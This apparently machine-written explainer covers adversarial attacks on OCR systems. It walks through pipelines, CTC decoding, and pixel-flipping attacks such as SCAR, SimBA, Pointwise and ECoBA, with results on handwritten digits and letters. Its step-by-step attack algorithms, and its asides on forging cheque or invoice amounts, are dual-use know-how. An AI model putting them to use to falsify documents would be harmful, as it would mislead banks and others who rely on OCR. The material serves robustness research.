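# Attacks on OCR systems: how changing a few pixels makes handwritten and printed text be misread

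## How text recognition works and how attacks on it are measured

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of printed or handwritten text into characters. Banks use it to read cheques, and other organisations use it on number plates, passports and invoices. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) took an image of the printed word "hail" and changed some pixels on the edges of its letters from black to white or white to black, aiming for changes a person would overlook. Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR system, then read the word as "fail".

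OCR output often goes straight into databases, search systems and other software, where a mistake can matter more than one wrong word in a scanned newspaper. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* that a wrong transcription in these systems can affect financial or legal decisions.

### From page to characters

An OCR system usually processes a page in several steps, which Song and Shmatikov (2018) describe in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*. The system first analyses the page layout to find blocks of text, and straightens the image if the text runs at an angle. It then cuts each block into images of single lines and scales them to match the images the recogniser was trained on. The recogniser, the model that maps an image to a character, word or line of text, turns each line into a series of probabilities, and a final decoding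 step turns these into text.

Recent systems keep the same order. In the pipeline that Markewich and Suo describe in *OCRia-nano-1* (November 2026), a small detector finds the lines, the software crops and straightens each one, and a recogniser reads the crop. Another tiny model checks which script the line is in and whether it is upside down. PP-OCRv5, described in the *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), also has a separate stage for line orientation. Its successor, *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scales every line to a height of 48 pixels. The network then reduces the height to a single row while largely preserving the width, leaving a sequence that runs from left to right like the text.

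The scaling step can weaken attacks that change only a few pixels. If the system shrinks a line from 96 pixels high to 48, each pixel that reaches the recogniser represents about four on the page, so the effect of altering a single pixel may be diluted. Experiments that give a small image directly to a recogniser avoid this problem.

### Binarisation

Many OCR systems also binarise the image, converting every pixel to either black or white. Grey values normally run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Balkanski and colleagues binarised their handwriting data with the rule ⌊x/128⌋, which divides the grey value x by 128 and rounds down. Values from 0 to 127 become 0, and values from 128 to 255 become 1. A row of four pixels with the values 12, 127, 128 and 240 therefore becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. The pixel at 128 gets the same value as the much lighter one at 240 and the opposite value to the one at 127,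 although no reader could tell 127 and 128 apart.

An attacker can spread faint changes of shade over a whole grey or colour image, but can only flip pixels to the opposite colour in a black-and-white one. A flipped pixel in the middle of a white area is easy to see.

A fixed cut-off at 128 is the simplest rule. Otsu's method instead chooses the cut-off from the spread of grey values in each image. *DohaScript* (2026), which presents a collection of handwritten Hindi, applied Otsu's method before running Tesseract but gave the original colour images to TrOCR, a newer recogniser. Binarisation is therefore common but not universal. *Improving Applicability of Deep Learning based Token Classification models during Training* (2025) lists it first among Tesseract's steps, whereas Song and Shmatikov describe Tesseract as using a neural network that takes grey-scale images of lines. Both can be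 true, since a system can binarise a page to find its lines and still pass grey pixels to the recogniser. An attacker who can supply grey images to such a system has more freedom than one who can only flip pixels between black and white.

### Two kinds of recogniser

A single-character classifier takes an image of one character and returns a probability for each possible class. Handwritten digits have ten classes, so the output is ten numbers that add up to 1, for example 0.90 for "4", 0.07 for "9" and 0.03 split among the other eight. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label, and researchers call that probability the model's confidence.

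Older OCR systems read a line by cutting it into characters and classifying each one. A bad cut spoils everything after it, which is one reason developers moved to line recognisers, models that take the whole line and return a sequence of characters. According to Tesseract's documentation, version 4 added a neural engine that reads lines and kept the old character-based engine as an option. Version 5 is current, but Balkanski and colleagues ran their tests on version 4.1.1.

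For a line image w pixels wide, the network that Song and Shmatikov describe produces w/3 sets of probabilities, each with 111 entries for the possible characters. A line 150 pixels wide gives 50 sets but may hold only 12 letters, so the system has to convert the sets into a shorter string without knowing in advance where each letter begins and ends.

The standard solution is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves et al. (2006) introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*. CTC adds a "blank" symbol, meaning no character, to the alphabet, and the network assigns a probability to every symbol at every position. An alignment is any sequence with one symbol per position. To turn an alignment into text, CTC merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. In Song and Shmatikov's example, the alignment [c, a, a, blank, t, t] becomes [c, a, blank, t] and then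 "cat". The blank also keeps real double letters apart. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains that an alignment for "hello" needs a blank between the two l's, or they would merge and the text would be "helo".

Many alignments can collapse to the same text. The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities at each position, and the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the alignments that collapse to it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable symbol at each position, so it can miss the most probable text. Suppose an image is so narrow that it has only two positions, and at both the network assigns 0.6 to the blank and 0.4 to the letter "l". Greedy decoding picks two blanks and returns an empty text, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But three alignments collapse to "l", namely [l, l], [l, blank] and [blank, l], and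 together they have a probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. Beam search reduces such errors by keeping a fixed number of the best candidates at each position and adding up the probabilities of alignments that give the same text.

Markewich and Suo decode greedily, which is fast, while Balkanski and colleagues used a beam of 100 candidates for a model that reads handwritten numbers. Neither method checks spelling on its own. Hannun notes that CTC treats the outputs at different positions as independent given the image, so it learns little about which letters tend to follow which. Developers can add a separate language model to compensate, but one that only rejected non-words would accept "fail" as readily as "hail".

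*Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) puts Tesseract 4.0 and EasyOCR, another open-source system, in the CTC family. TrOCR instead uses an encoder to process the image and a decoder to generate the text. Large vision-language models produce the text of a whole page.

### The handwriting datasets

Much of the evidence about small pixel changes comes from two collections of single characters. MNIST, which dates from 1998, holds 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a grey-scale image of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in all. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) cites several groups with accuracies above 99.7% on MNIST, and some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels. MNIST is therefore a poor measure of progress in recognition, but it is convenient for testing attacks because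 models read nearly every image correctly before it is altered.

Cohen and colleagues built EMNIST, which adds letters in the same format. Both collections come from forms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered from census employees and high-school students. The original scans were black and white, at 128 × 128 pixels per character. Cohen and colleagues blurred each character slightly, cropped and centred it, and shrank it to 28 × 28, which produced the shades of grey. Balkanski and colleagues made the images black and white again when they binarised them, but at a much lower resolution than the original scans.

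According to NIST, the Letters part of EMNIST contains 145,600 characters in 26 classes that merge upper and lower case. Balkanski and colleagues kept only the lower-case letters, reasoning that reading "A" as "a" does not change a word's meaning.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misreads it while a person still reads it correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model produces any wrong reading, such as "fail", "bail" or "hall" for "hail". A targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces a reading the attacker chose in advance. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat the untargeted attack as strictly weaker, since anyone who can force a chosen error can also force some error. The difference matters in practice for text because an attacker who wants to change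 the sum on an invoice gains nothing from a random string.

The definition also requires the altered image to stay close to the original, and researchers measure closeness in three main ways:

- **L0 distance** is the number of pixels that differ.
- **L2 distance** is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root.
- **L∞ distance** is the largest change to any one pixel.

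Consider an image of just four pixels with the values (0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Change | New image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one pixel | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip two pixels | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Shift every pixel by 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The faint shift is the largest of the three changes by L0 and the smallest by L2 and L∞. Binarisation would also erase it, because 0.1 rounds back to black and 0.9 to white. Between two black-and-white images, L∞ is 1 if any pixel differs, and L2 is the square root of L0, so L0 is the natural measure for flips. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed.

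None of these distances matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. L0 ignores the position of changed pixels, so a black speck on white paper counts the same as a slightly thicker stroke, though only the speck catches the eye. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports a study with 349 participants in which nearly everyone still recognised the images when up to 5.61% of pixels were altered, or 44 pixels of an MNIST digit. At up to 14.29%, or 112 pixels, 90% of participants still did. People can recognise a digit even when they notice that it has been tampered with, so these figures measure how much alteration leaves a digit legible, not how much goes unnoticed.

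An attack normally has a budget, k, which is the largest L0 distance it may use. Its success rate is the share of images it causes the recogniser to misread within that budget. Balkanski and colleagues attack only images the recogniser already reads correctly, so its ordinary mistakes do not inflate the success rate. They also count queries, the number of times an attack submits an image to the recogniser to see its output. A success-rate curve plots the success rate against the number of flips or queries.

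### What the attacker can see

How many queries an attack needs depends heavily on what the system returns for each one. At one extreme, called a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker can then compute gradients, which show for every pixel at once whether making it lighter or darker would push the model towards an error. Song and Shmatikov assume this much access, which is realistic for Tesseract because anyone can download the trained model.

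In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's confidence values but not its internal workings. Suppose the model's confidence in "hail" drops from 0.90 to 0.80 when the attacker flips one pixel. This drop of 0.10 is the gain from that pixel, which the attacker can compare with the gain from other pixels. Testing each pixel takes one query, so testing every pixel of an MNIST digit once takes 784. SCAR, an algorithm that Balkanski and colleagues designed for this setting, uses fewer queries by trying the more promising pixels first.

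Some services return a label without a confidence score. A pixel flip that lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.55 then looks the same to the attacker as one that does nothing, so the attacker learns something only when the label changes.

Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who receives only a string of text. They rank this as less useful than a label, because a label comes from a known, finite list, while a string can have any length and content. The attacker has to devise a measure of progress, for instance by comparing the new text with the old. On a long page, that comparison can reveal partial success, such as a few changed words, but on a single word it provides much less information.

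An attacker with little access can also train a substitute model on the real model's answers and run a white-box attack on the substitute, in the hope that the altered image fools both. Carlini and Wagner give this as a reason to take white-box attacks seriously even when a company keeps its model secret. Sun and colleagues are more doubtful that this would work against models that read whole documents, because training a substitute would need a large labelled collection of pages and the changes might not fool the real model.

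## Choosing which pixels to flip

An attacker who can only turn black pixels white and white pixels black has to decide which ones to flip. Balkanski and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. An image x has d pixels, each with the value 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the recogniser returns a confidence C(x) in the true label. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves this problem:

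minimise C(x′), subject to L0(x, x′) ≤ k

Here L0(x, x′) is the number of pixels that differ between the two images, and k is the most pixels the attacker may change. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead maximises the model's confidence in a chosen wrong label.

A recogniser misreads a character when a wrong label scores higher than the true one, so low confidence in the true label is not always enough. If it assigns 0.40 to "4" and 0.35 to "9", it still reads "4". If the scores are 0.45 and 0.50, it reads "9", despite its higher confidence in "4". Balkanski and colleagues therefore end an attack when the label changes, regardless of confidence. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which attacks colour images, instead minimises the true label's score minus the highest other score. This difference becomes negative when the model misclassifies the image.

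The budget has to suit the image, since 20 flips are a lot for a small digit and very few for a full page. Balkanski and colleagues set the budget, k, to one fifth of the average number of foreground (text) pixels per character. A digit with 100 text pixels gets 20 flips, and a six-character number plate with 600 text pixels also gets 20 for the whole plate.

Testing every possible set of pixels would take too long. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and there are 784!/(7! × 777!), or about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, ways to choose seven of them. At a million queries a second, testing them all would take about 1,100 years. Seven is a realistic number, because Balkanski and colleagues fooled one network on 80% of their digits with seven flips or fewer. Their images of handwritten numbers have about 50,000 pixels, so there are about 1.5 × 10²⁹ ways to choose seven.

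### Why gradient steps fail

Most attacks on grey-scale and colour images change many pixel values by small amounts. They compute the gradient, take a small step along it and repeat.

Binarisation erases such steps, as it would erase the faint shift in the earlier four-pixel example. The recogniser receives the same image and returns the same confidence, so the attacker also learns nothing from the query. Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring the change in confidence, and they fail for the same reason.

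Larger steps still change pixels after rounding, but they flip too many. With a step of 0.6, every black pixel that the gradient would lighten turns white, and every white pixel that it would darken turns black. If half the pixels in an MNIST image meet these conditions, the attack flips 392 pixels in one step, far more than the 112 altered pixels that most participants in the legibility study could tolerate.

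Small changes to a pixel's value almost never change the result of rounding it to black or white, so an ordinary gradient computed through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can partly get around this with a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if rounding left values unchanged. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Their attacks could also submit grey pixels, so they could turn a black pixel white by raising it only to the cut-off of 0.5, whereas an attacker limited to black and white has to make the full change.

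Attacks that alter one pixel at a time are easier to adapt to black-and-white images. A large step flips only one pixel instead of hundreds, and the attacker can choose that pixel by trial and error.

### The plain greedy search

Balkanski and colleagues first describe a simple version of their attack, which they call Vanilla-SCAR. It works as follows:

1. Submit the image and note the confidence in the true label.
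2. Flip one pixel, submit the result, note the new confidence and flip the pixel back. Do this for every pixel in the image.
3. Make the flip that gave the lowest confidence permanent.
4. Stop if the label has changed or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the altered image.

The search is greedy because it takes the best single flip each time without looking ahead. For an MNIST digit, each flip it keeps requires 784 queries, so seven flips require 5,488. That is trillions of times fewer than testing every set of seven, but it can still be expensive. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) lists the price of Google's image-recognition service as $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, the seven flips would cost about $8, but a single flip in a 50,000-pixel image would cost $75.

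Greedy search can miss the best set of pixels. Consider three pixels, A, B and C, with these invented confidences in the true label:

| Pixels flipped | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.70 |
| B | 0.85 |
| C | 0.85 |
| A and B | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.30 |

Vanilla-SCAR flips A first, because that flip lowers the confidence most, and then C, which brings the confidence to 0.60. Flipping B and C instead would have brought it to 0.30. This could happen if B and C together filled a gap in a stroke, since filling half the gap changes little. In a linear model with two classes, each flip shifts the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other flips, so the greedy choice is also the best one, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

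A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the number of flips needed to fool a recogniser. If Vanilla-SCAR succeeds with seven flips, a better search might do it with five. Schott and colleagues make the same point about attacks in general, so they run many different attacks on each image and keep the smallest change that works.

The search can also get stuck, because the published pseudocode has no rule against flipping a pixel back. If the attack reaches an image where every possible flip would raise the confidence, it still makes the flip that raises it least, and the best next move may be to undo that flip. It could then alternate between two images forever without using up its budget, since undoing a flip reduces the L0 distance. A working program needs a cap on queries or a ban on undoing flips.

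No search method is guaranteed to succeed against every recogniser within a fixed number of flips. Balkanski and colleagues prove that for images of d pixels and m classes, there is a simple linear classifier for which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label after any d/4 − √(2d log m)/2 flips, or about 165 for 784 pixels and ten classes. The proof gives each class a random black-and-white template, which serves as its robust image, and shows that all the templates can differ from one another in at least 332 of their 784 pixels. These templates look like static on a screen, so we can learn little from the theorem about images of real digits.

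### Keeping the changes on the edges of strokes

Vanilla-SCAR can flip a pixel anywhere in the image, so it can leave conspicuous specks in an empty background. The full attack, SCAR, avoids most of these by scanning only the pixels on the edges of strokes. Balkanski and colleagues count a black or white pixel as an edge pixel if at least one of its eight neighbours is the other colour.

For example, a black bar 3 pixels wide and 10 pixels tall in the middle of a white image has 30 black pixels. Eight of them have only black neighbours, so the other 22 are on the edge. A ring of 30 white pixels surrounds the bar. SCAR therefore has 52 candidates, compared with 784 for Vanilla-SCAR, and a complete scan takes 52 queries.

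The edge changes with each flip. If SCAR blackens a white pixel beside the bar, the white pixels next to that pixel also become edge pixels. The attack can then extend a spur outwards one pixel at a time, or cut into a stroke from the side. The changes look more like rough printing or an unsteady pen than scattered dirt.

The edge rule makes SCAR flip more pixels. Suppose that blackening a pixel in the hollow of a "0" would lower the confidence by 0.30, while the best edge pixel would lower it by only 0.18. SCAR has to flip the edge pixel and may need another flip later to make up the difference. Balkanski and colleagues report that images made under the edge rule differ from the originals in more pixels, but that the changes are much less noticeable. They support the claim about visibility with sample images and did not test it on human readers. The claim is still plausible, and if it is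 right, a forger might well prefer SCAR's results even though they are slightly worse than Vanilla-SCAR's when judged by L0 distance alone.

### Reusing what earlier queries revealed

Even with the edge rule, scanning every candidate before each flip wastes queries. SCAR reduces the waste by using the gains it has already measured. The gain of a pixel p in the current image x′ is

gain(p) = C(x′) − C(x′ ⊕ p),

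where x′ ⊕ p is the same image with p flipped. A gain can also be negative. If the confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.83, the gain is −0.03, and the flip has made the recogniser more certain of the correct reading. Gains change after every flip because the pixels interact, so an old gain is only a hint about the current one.

Balkanski and colleagues rely on two patterns. Pixels close together tend to have similar gains, and a pixel with a high gain at one step tends to have a high gain at the next. Before each flip, SCAR first tests the eight neighbours of the pixel it has just flipped and any pixels whose last measured gain was at least 0.1. If the highest gain among these is still at least 0.1, SCAR flips that pixel. Otherwise, it scans all the edge pixels and flips the one with the highest gain, even if that gain is below 0.1.

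Suppose an attack needs eight flips on an image with 200 edge pixels. For simplicity, assume that the number of edge pixels stays the same and that each shortlist has ten candidates, made up of eight neighbours and two pixels that had high gains earlier. SCAR has no shortlist for the first flip, so it scans the whole edge. Suppose also that the shortlist yields nothing at the fifth flip.

| Flip | Pixels tested | Queries |
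|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 edge pixels | 200 |
| 2nd to 4th | 10 candidates for each flip | 30 |
| 5th | 10 candidates in vain, then 200 edge pixels | 210 |
| 6th to 8th | 10 candidates for each flip | 30 |
| Total | | 470 |

The total leaves out the one query made on the original image. Vanilla-SCAR would need 8 × 784 = 6,272 queries for eight flips on an MNIST-sized image. Without a shortlist, scanning the edge before every flip would take 8 × 200 = 1,600. In this example, the edge rule saves more queries than the shortlist, though the shortlist cuts the remaining queries by about 70%. If the shortlist failed every time after the first flip, SCAR would need 200 + 7 × 210 = 1,670 queries, slightly more than without a shortlist.

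The threshold determines how often the shortlist works. Balkanski and colleagues use 0.1 in their experiments. With a higher threshold, SCAR would reject more shortlists and scan the edge more often, which takes more queries but finds better pixels. A lower threshold would save queries, but SCAR would need more flips because it would accept less effective pixels.

A threshold of 0.1 is hard to reach when the recogniser is very confident. A model with two classes typically computes a score for each class and turns the difference between the scores into a probability. A difference of 7 gives a confidence of 0.9991 and a difference of 6 gives 0.9975, so a flip that reduces the difference from 7 to 6 has a gain of less than 0.002. A flip that reduces it from 1 to 0 lowers the confidence from 0.73 to 0.50, a gain of 0.23. Against a very confident recogniser, SCAR may have to scan the whole edge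 several times before the shortlist becomes useful.

The evidence for the two regularities is limited but supportive. In an attack on the printed word "idle", Balkanski and colleagues found that most pixels with a large gain had at least one neighbour with a large gain, which supports testing neighbours first. They also note that the pixels with the smallest gains often stayed among the smallest from one step to the next. SCAR relies on a slightly different pattern, in which the largest gains persist. Its results give stronger support, since on digits and printed words it needed fewer queries than Vanilla-SCAR and only slightly more flips.

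Neighbouring pixels are likely to matter together because turning one character into another often means closing a gap, or cutting or lengthening a stroke, and each of these involves a run of adjacent pixels. Once one flip has begun to close a gap, the next useful flip is likely to be beside it.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already used a similar local search of neighbouring pixels on grey-scale and colour images in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. Their attack starts by testing a random 10% of the pixels, or 78 in an MNIST digit. It alters the five with the greatest effect, then tests the pixels in a square extending five pixels in every direction from each one. It repeats these two steps for up to 150 rounds. To avoid working on the same few pixels repeatedly, it leaves each altered pixel alone for the next 30 rounds.

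A square that reaches five pixels in every direction covers 11 × 11 = 121 pixels, so five squares that do not overlap cover 605, which is most of an MNIST image. The local search therefore saves little there, although it would help much more on a large photograph. SCAR searches only the eight pixels touching the last flip, which keeps its list of candidates short. If none of them helps, it can return to searching the whole edge, whereas the older attack keeps searching around the pixels it has just changed.

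SCAR's pseudocode applies the edge rule to full scans but not to the neighbours on the shortlist. If SCAR whitens a lone black pixel at the tip of a stroke, some of that pixel's white neighbours may no longer touch anything black. The pseudocode would still allow SCAR to flip one of them, leaving an isolated speck. Balkanski and colleagues write that SCAR considers only edge pixels, so a program that follows their description should also apply the rule to the neighbours.

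A targeted version differs only in that it measures gain as the rise in confidence in the chosen wrong label and continues until the recogniser returns that label. Balkanski and colleagues build on this version to attack the two recognisers that read the amounts on a bank cheque.

### Random flips

Balkanski and colleagues compare SCAR with two older attacks that they adapted to black-and-white images. One is SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), which Guo and colleagues designed for colour photographs. It tries a random change and keeps it if the confidence in the true label falls, rather than searching for the best change.

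In the original version, SimBA picks one colour value of one pixel and adds a fixed amount to it. If that does not lower the confidence, it tries subtracting the same amount. If neither works, it leaves the value unchanged. It never picks the same value twice, so its changes cannot cancel each other out. Guo and colleagues reason that if a small change is enough to cause an error, the attacker does not need to be too careful about its direction. Each attempt takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, because the first try often succeeds.

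This works well on photographs, where hundreds of small colour changes can go unnoticed because each one is faint. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the pixel version of SimBA needed a median of 944 queries for an untargeted attack, or roughly 650 attempts at 1.4 to 1.5 queries each.

SimBA loses both of these advantages on a black-and-white image. Each change flips a pixel completely, so hundreds of changes would ruin the image. A pixel also has only one other value, so SimBA can't try a second direction. Guo and colleagues found that for 73% of randomly chosen pixel changes on an ImageNet photograph, either adding or subtracting lowered the confidence. That share should be lower when only one direction is available. For the word "idle", Balkanski and colleagues found that most flips raised the confidence in the correct reading.

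SimBA rejects those harmful flips, so they use queries but not the flip budget. Flips that help only slightly are a greater problem. Suppose a recogniser's confidence in the true label is 0.90 and the reading changes once it drops below 0.50. Flipping one pixel lowers the confidence by 0.25, flipping another lowers it by 0.20, and flipping any of 100 others lowers it by 0.005. Assume that these reductions add up. A greedy search flips the two best pixels and succeeds. SimBA tries pixels in random order and accepts any of these 102. With a budget of 20 flips, it succeeds only if both of the best pixels are among the first 20 it accepts, which has a probability of (20 × 19)/(102 × 101), or about 4%.

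SimBA still needs few queries. It tests each pixel of an MNIST digit at most once, so after reading the original it uses at most 784 queries, the number Vanilla-SCAR uses for a single flip. This suits an attacker who has few queries and can accept a visibly dirty image. But in the example with pixels A, B and C, a pixel that does little at first becomes valuable once another has changed. SimBA misses such a pixel if it tests it too early, because it never tests a pixel twice.

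### Adding noise and then removing it

Schott and colleagues designed the other rival, Pointwise, to alter as few pixels as possible using only the recogniser's label, without confidence values. It works in the opposite direction, first adding salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the recogniser misreads the image. It then goes through the altered pixels one by one and restores each to its original colour if the image stays misread, repeating this until it can restore no more.

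Suppose the recogniser first errs after the noise has flipped 60 pixels. In its first pass, Pointwise tests all 60 and restores 45. In the second, it tests the remaining 15 and restores three that it could not restore earlier, when other pixels had different values. In the third, it tests the last 12, finds that restoring any one of them would undo the error, and stops. The three passes take 60 + 15 + 12 = 87 queries, in addition to those used to add the noise.

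Pointwise can work without confidence values because it starts from an image that is already misread. Each time it restores a pixel, the label shows whether the attack still depends on changing that pixel.

The final set of 12 flips is minimal in the sense that restoring any one of those pixels would bring back the correct reading, but a completely different set of five might also have fooled the recogniser. Pointwise can keep only pixels that the noise flipped, so if the most effective pixel was not among the original 60, the attack cannot flip it. The order in which it restores pixels also matters, because restoring one may mean that another has to stay flipped. Running the attack several times with different noise would help, but would take more queries.

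The surviving flips can be anywhere in the image, so they are often easy to see. Balkanski and colleagues found that SCAR usually needed fewer flips than Pointwise. The comparison is somewhat uneven because SCAR uses the confidence after every query, which Pointwise ignores. Pointwise would therefore still work against a service that returns only a label, but SCAR could not run unmodified.

### Pairing added and erased ink

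A later attack, the Efficient Combinatorial Black-box Adversarial Attack (ECoBA), keeps the amount of ink constant. Bayram and Barner (2022) designed it for black-and-white images and tested it on two datasets and three networks in *A Black-Box Attack on Optical Character Recognition Systems*.

*A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the ECoBA attack chooses pixels. ECoBA flips each background pixel in turn, which adds ink, and records the effect on the recogniser. It then does the same for each pixel of the character, which erases ink. It ranks the pixels in each group by how much error they cause, then pairs the top pixel to add with the top pixel to erase, the second with the second, and so on. The attack flips both pixels in a pair together.

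If ECoBA builds these lists once, from the original image, it needs 784 queries to rank every pixel of an MNIST digit and then one more to check the result after each pair of flips. Vanilla-SCAR needs 784 queries for every flip. However, a single ranking doesn't account for how pixels interact. In the example with pixels A, B and C, neither B nor C would rank highly, although flipping them together is the best choice.

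The pairing also constrains ECoBA, which has to match every erased pixel with an added one, whereas SCAR can erase three pixels in a row if those have the highest gains. If a "9" becomes a "4" mainly by losing the top of its loop, the added pixels, which are half the flips, may do little. However, the pairing keeps the number of black pixels the same, so a check that only measured the amount of ink on the page would not detect the change.

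According to the survey, ECoBA's budget k counts pairs of flips, so k = 1 means two flips and k = 5 means ten. ECoBA's success rate at k = 5 is therefore comparable with SCAR's at ten flips.

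## Handwritten digits and letters

Balkanski and colleagues first tested SCAR and competing attacks on single handwritten characters. They trained five types of model on black-and-white images, once on the MNIST digits and once on the EMNIST lower-case letters.

| Model | How it works | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adds up weighted pixel values for each class | 91.9% | 80.9% |
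| Support vector machine | Places boundaries as far as possible from the nearest training images | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| Two-layer perceptron | Passes the pixels through two layers of 512 units | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| LeNet-5 | A convolutional network design from 1998 | 99.0% | 94.3% |
| CNN | A convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters | 99.0% | 95.0% |

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it can detect the same piece of a stroke in different places. The other three models take the pixels as one long list, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Every model did worse on letters, which have 26 classes instead of ten, some of them very similar, such as a handwritten "g" and "q".

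Balkanski and colleagues randomly chose ten correctly read images from each class to attack, for a total of 100 digits and 260 letters. If the limit on flipped pixels were one fifth of the number of foreground pixels, a thin "1" with 45 foreground pixels would allow 9 flips, and a heavy "0" with 150 would allow 30.

### How often each attack succeeded

Balkanski and colleagues discuss two combinations in detail, the CNN on digits and LeNet-5 on letters.

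| Attack | CNN on digits | LeNet-5 on letters | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-SCAR | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Fewest |
| SCAR | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Slightly more |
| Pointwise | About 85% | About 98% | More than SCAR |
| SimBA | About 40% | About 65% | Most |

Vanilla-SCAR misled the CNN on 80% of the digits with at most seven flips. Seven pixels are only 0.9% of an MNIST image, but most of the image is blank, and for a digit with 100 foreground pixels they are equivalent to 7% of the ink. Even so, nearly everyone in the legibility study could recognise the image with 44 pixels altered. SCAR used far fewer queries than Vanilla-SCAR and had a very similar success rate at each number of flips.

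SimBA reached its final success rates after very few queries, then stopped improving because it had used all its allowed pixel flips. It still misled the CNN on about 40% of the digits, which is a lot for an attack that picks pixels at random.

Pointwise did much better, although it uses only the label. It presumably failed on images where more flips remained at the end than the budget allowed.

Both SimBA and Pointwise had more success on letters than on digits. This may be because a letter has more possible wrong readings, some of which differ from it by only a few pixels. But the letters were tested on LeNet-5 and the digits on the CNN, so the difference may instead be because LeNet-5 is easier to fool.

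The simpler models were vulnerable too. Balkanski and colleagues attacked all five models on both collections and report that only SCAR and Vanilla-SCAR consistently had success rates close to 100%. They describe the CNN and LeNet-5 results as representative of the neural networks, including the perceptron. The number of flips may have differed more for logistic regression and the support vector machine, which are not neural networks. The CNN makes about one eighth as many errors on ordinary digits as logistic regression does, but its greater accuracy gave it little protection against an attacker with the full budget.

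### Grey-scale digits

An attacker with access to the model's gradients and a full range of greys has more options than SCAR, but does not necessarily change fewer pixels. In *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, Kanzow and Weiß (2025) attacked grey-scale MNIST digits, and their best method changed about 11 pixels per image on average.

Their network had four convolutional layers and read 99.22% of the test digits correctly. They attacked the first 100 images of the training set by looking for a change δ that solves this problem:

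minimise F(δ)/ρ + L0(δ)

Here L0(δ) is the number of pixels changed, and F(δ) is a score that falls as the network becomes less confident in the true label and more confident in the others. Changing one more pixel is worthwhile only if it lowers F by more than ρ. Kanzow and Weiß started with ρ = 10 and repeatedly multiplied it by 0.9 until the solution made the network misclassify the image. After seven reductions, for example, ρ is about 4.8. The search therefore starts with only the pixels that have a large effect on F and gradually includes less effective ones.

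They solved the problem in three ways, and the average number of changed pixels varied widely:

| Method | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|
| Penalty method with a spectral gradient solver | About 11 |
| Direct thresholding | About 17 |
| Penalty method with a proximal solver | About 29 |

The network and images were the same each time, so the difference between 11 and 29 comes entirely from the search method. Someone who had tried only the third method might have concluded that the network was more than twice as robust as it was. Even 11 may overstate the number of pixels needed. Kanzow and Weiß describe their score F as a heuristic. It is the logarithm of the true label's probability minus the sum of the logarithms for all nine wrong labels. Raising the probability of a wrong label from 0.0001 to 0.001 improves F as much as raising it from 0.05 to 0.5, though only the second change brings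 the network close to an error. An attack that concentrated on the most promising wrong digit might need fewer pixels, and Kanzow and Weiß suggest that a "1" is easier to turn into a "7" than into an "8".

Their average of 11 is not directly comparable with the seven flips in the SCAR experiments. Seven flips were enough for the easiest 80% of the digits, while an average includes the hardest. If 80 digits needed five flips each and another 20 needed 20 each, five flips would be enough for 80% of the digits, but the average would be eight. The networks were also different.

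Grey images also limit an attacker in one respect, because a mid-grey pixel can change by at most half as much as a pixel flipped between black and white. Black-and-white images also take less computation, which Bayram and Barner consider a significant advantage over grey and colour images.

Other work suggests that early attacks changed more pixels than necessary. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) developed Sparse-RS, a score-based attack that, like SimBA, relies on random search. They report that it outperformed all the earlier L0 attacks in their comparison on MNIST, including white-box ones. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradients and use the same random search, so this result means the white-box attacks had missed better solutions.

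*σ-zero* (2024) uses gradients again and shows how researchers now run such comparisons. It attacks all 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, using two networks whose developers had trained them on attacked images to make them harder to fool. Like Balkanski and colleagues, it reports the share of attacks that succeed within k pixels. It also reports the median number of pixels, which is not distorted by a few digits that are unusually hard to attack.

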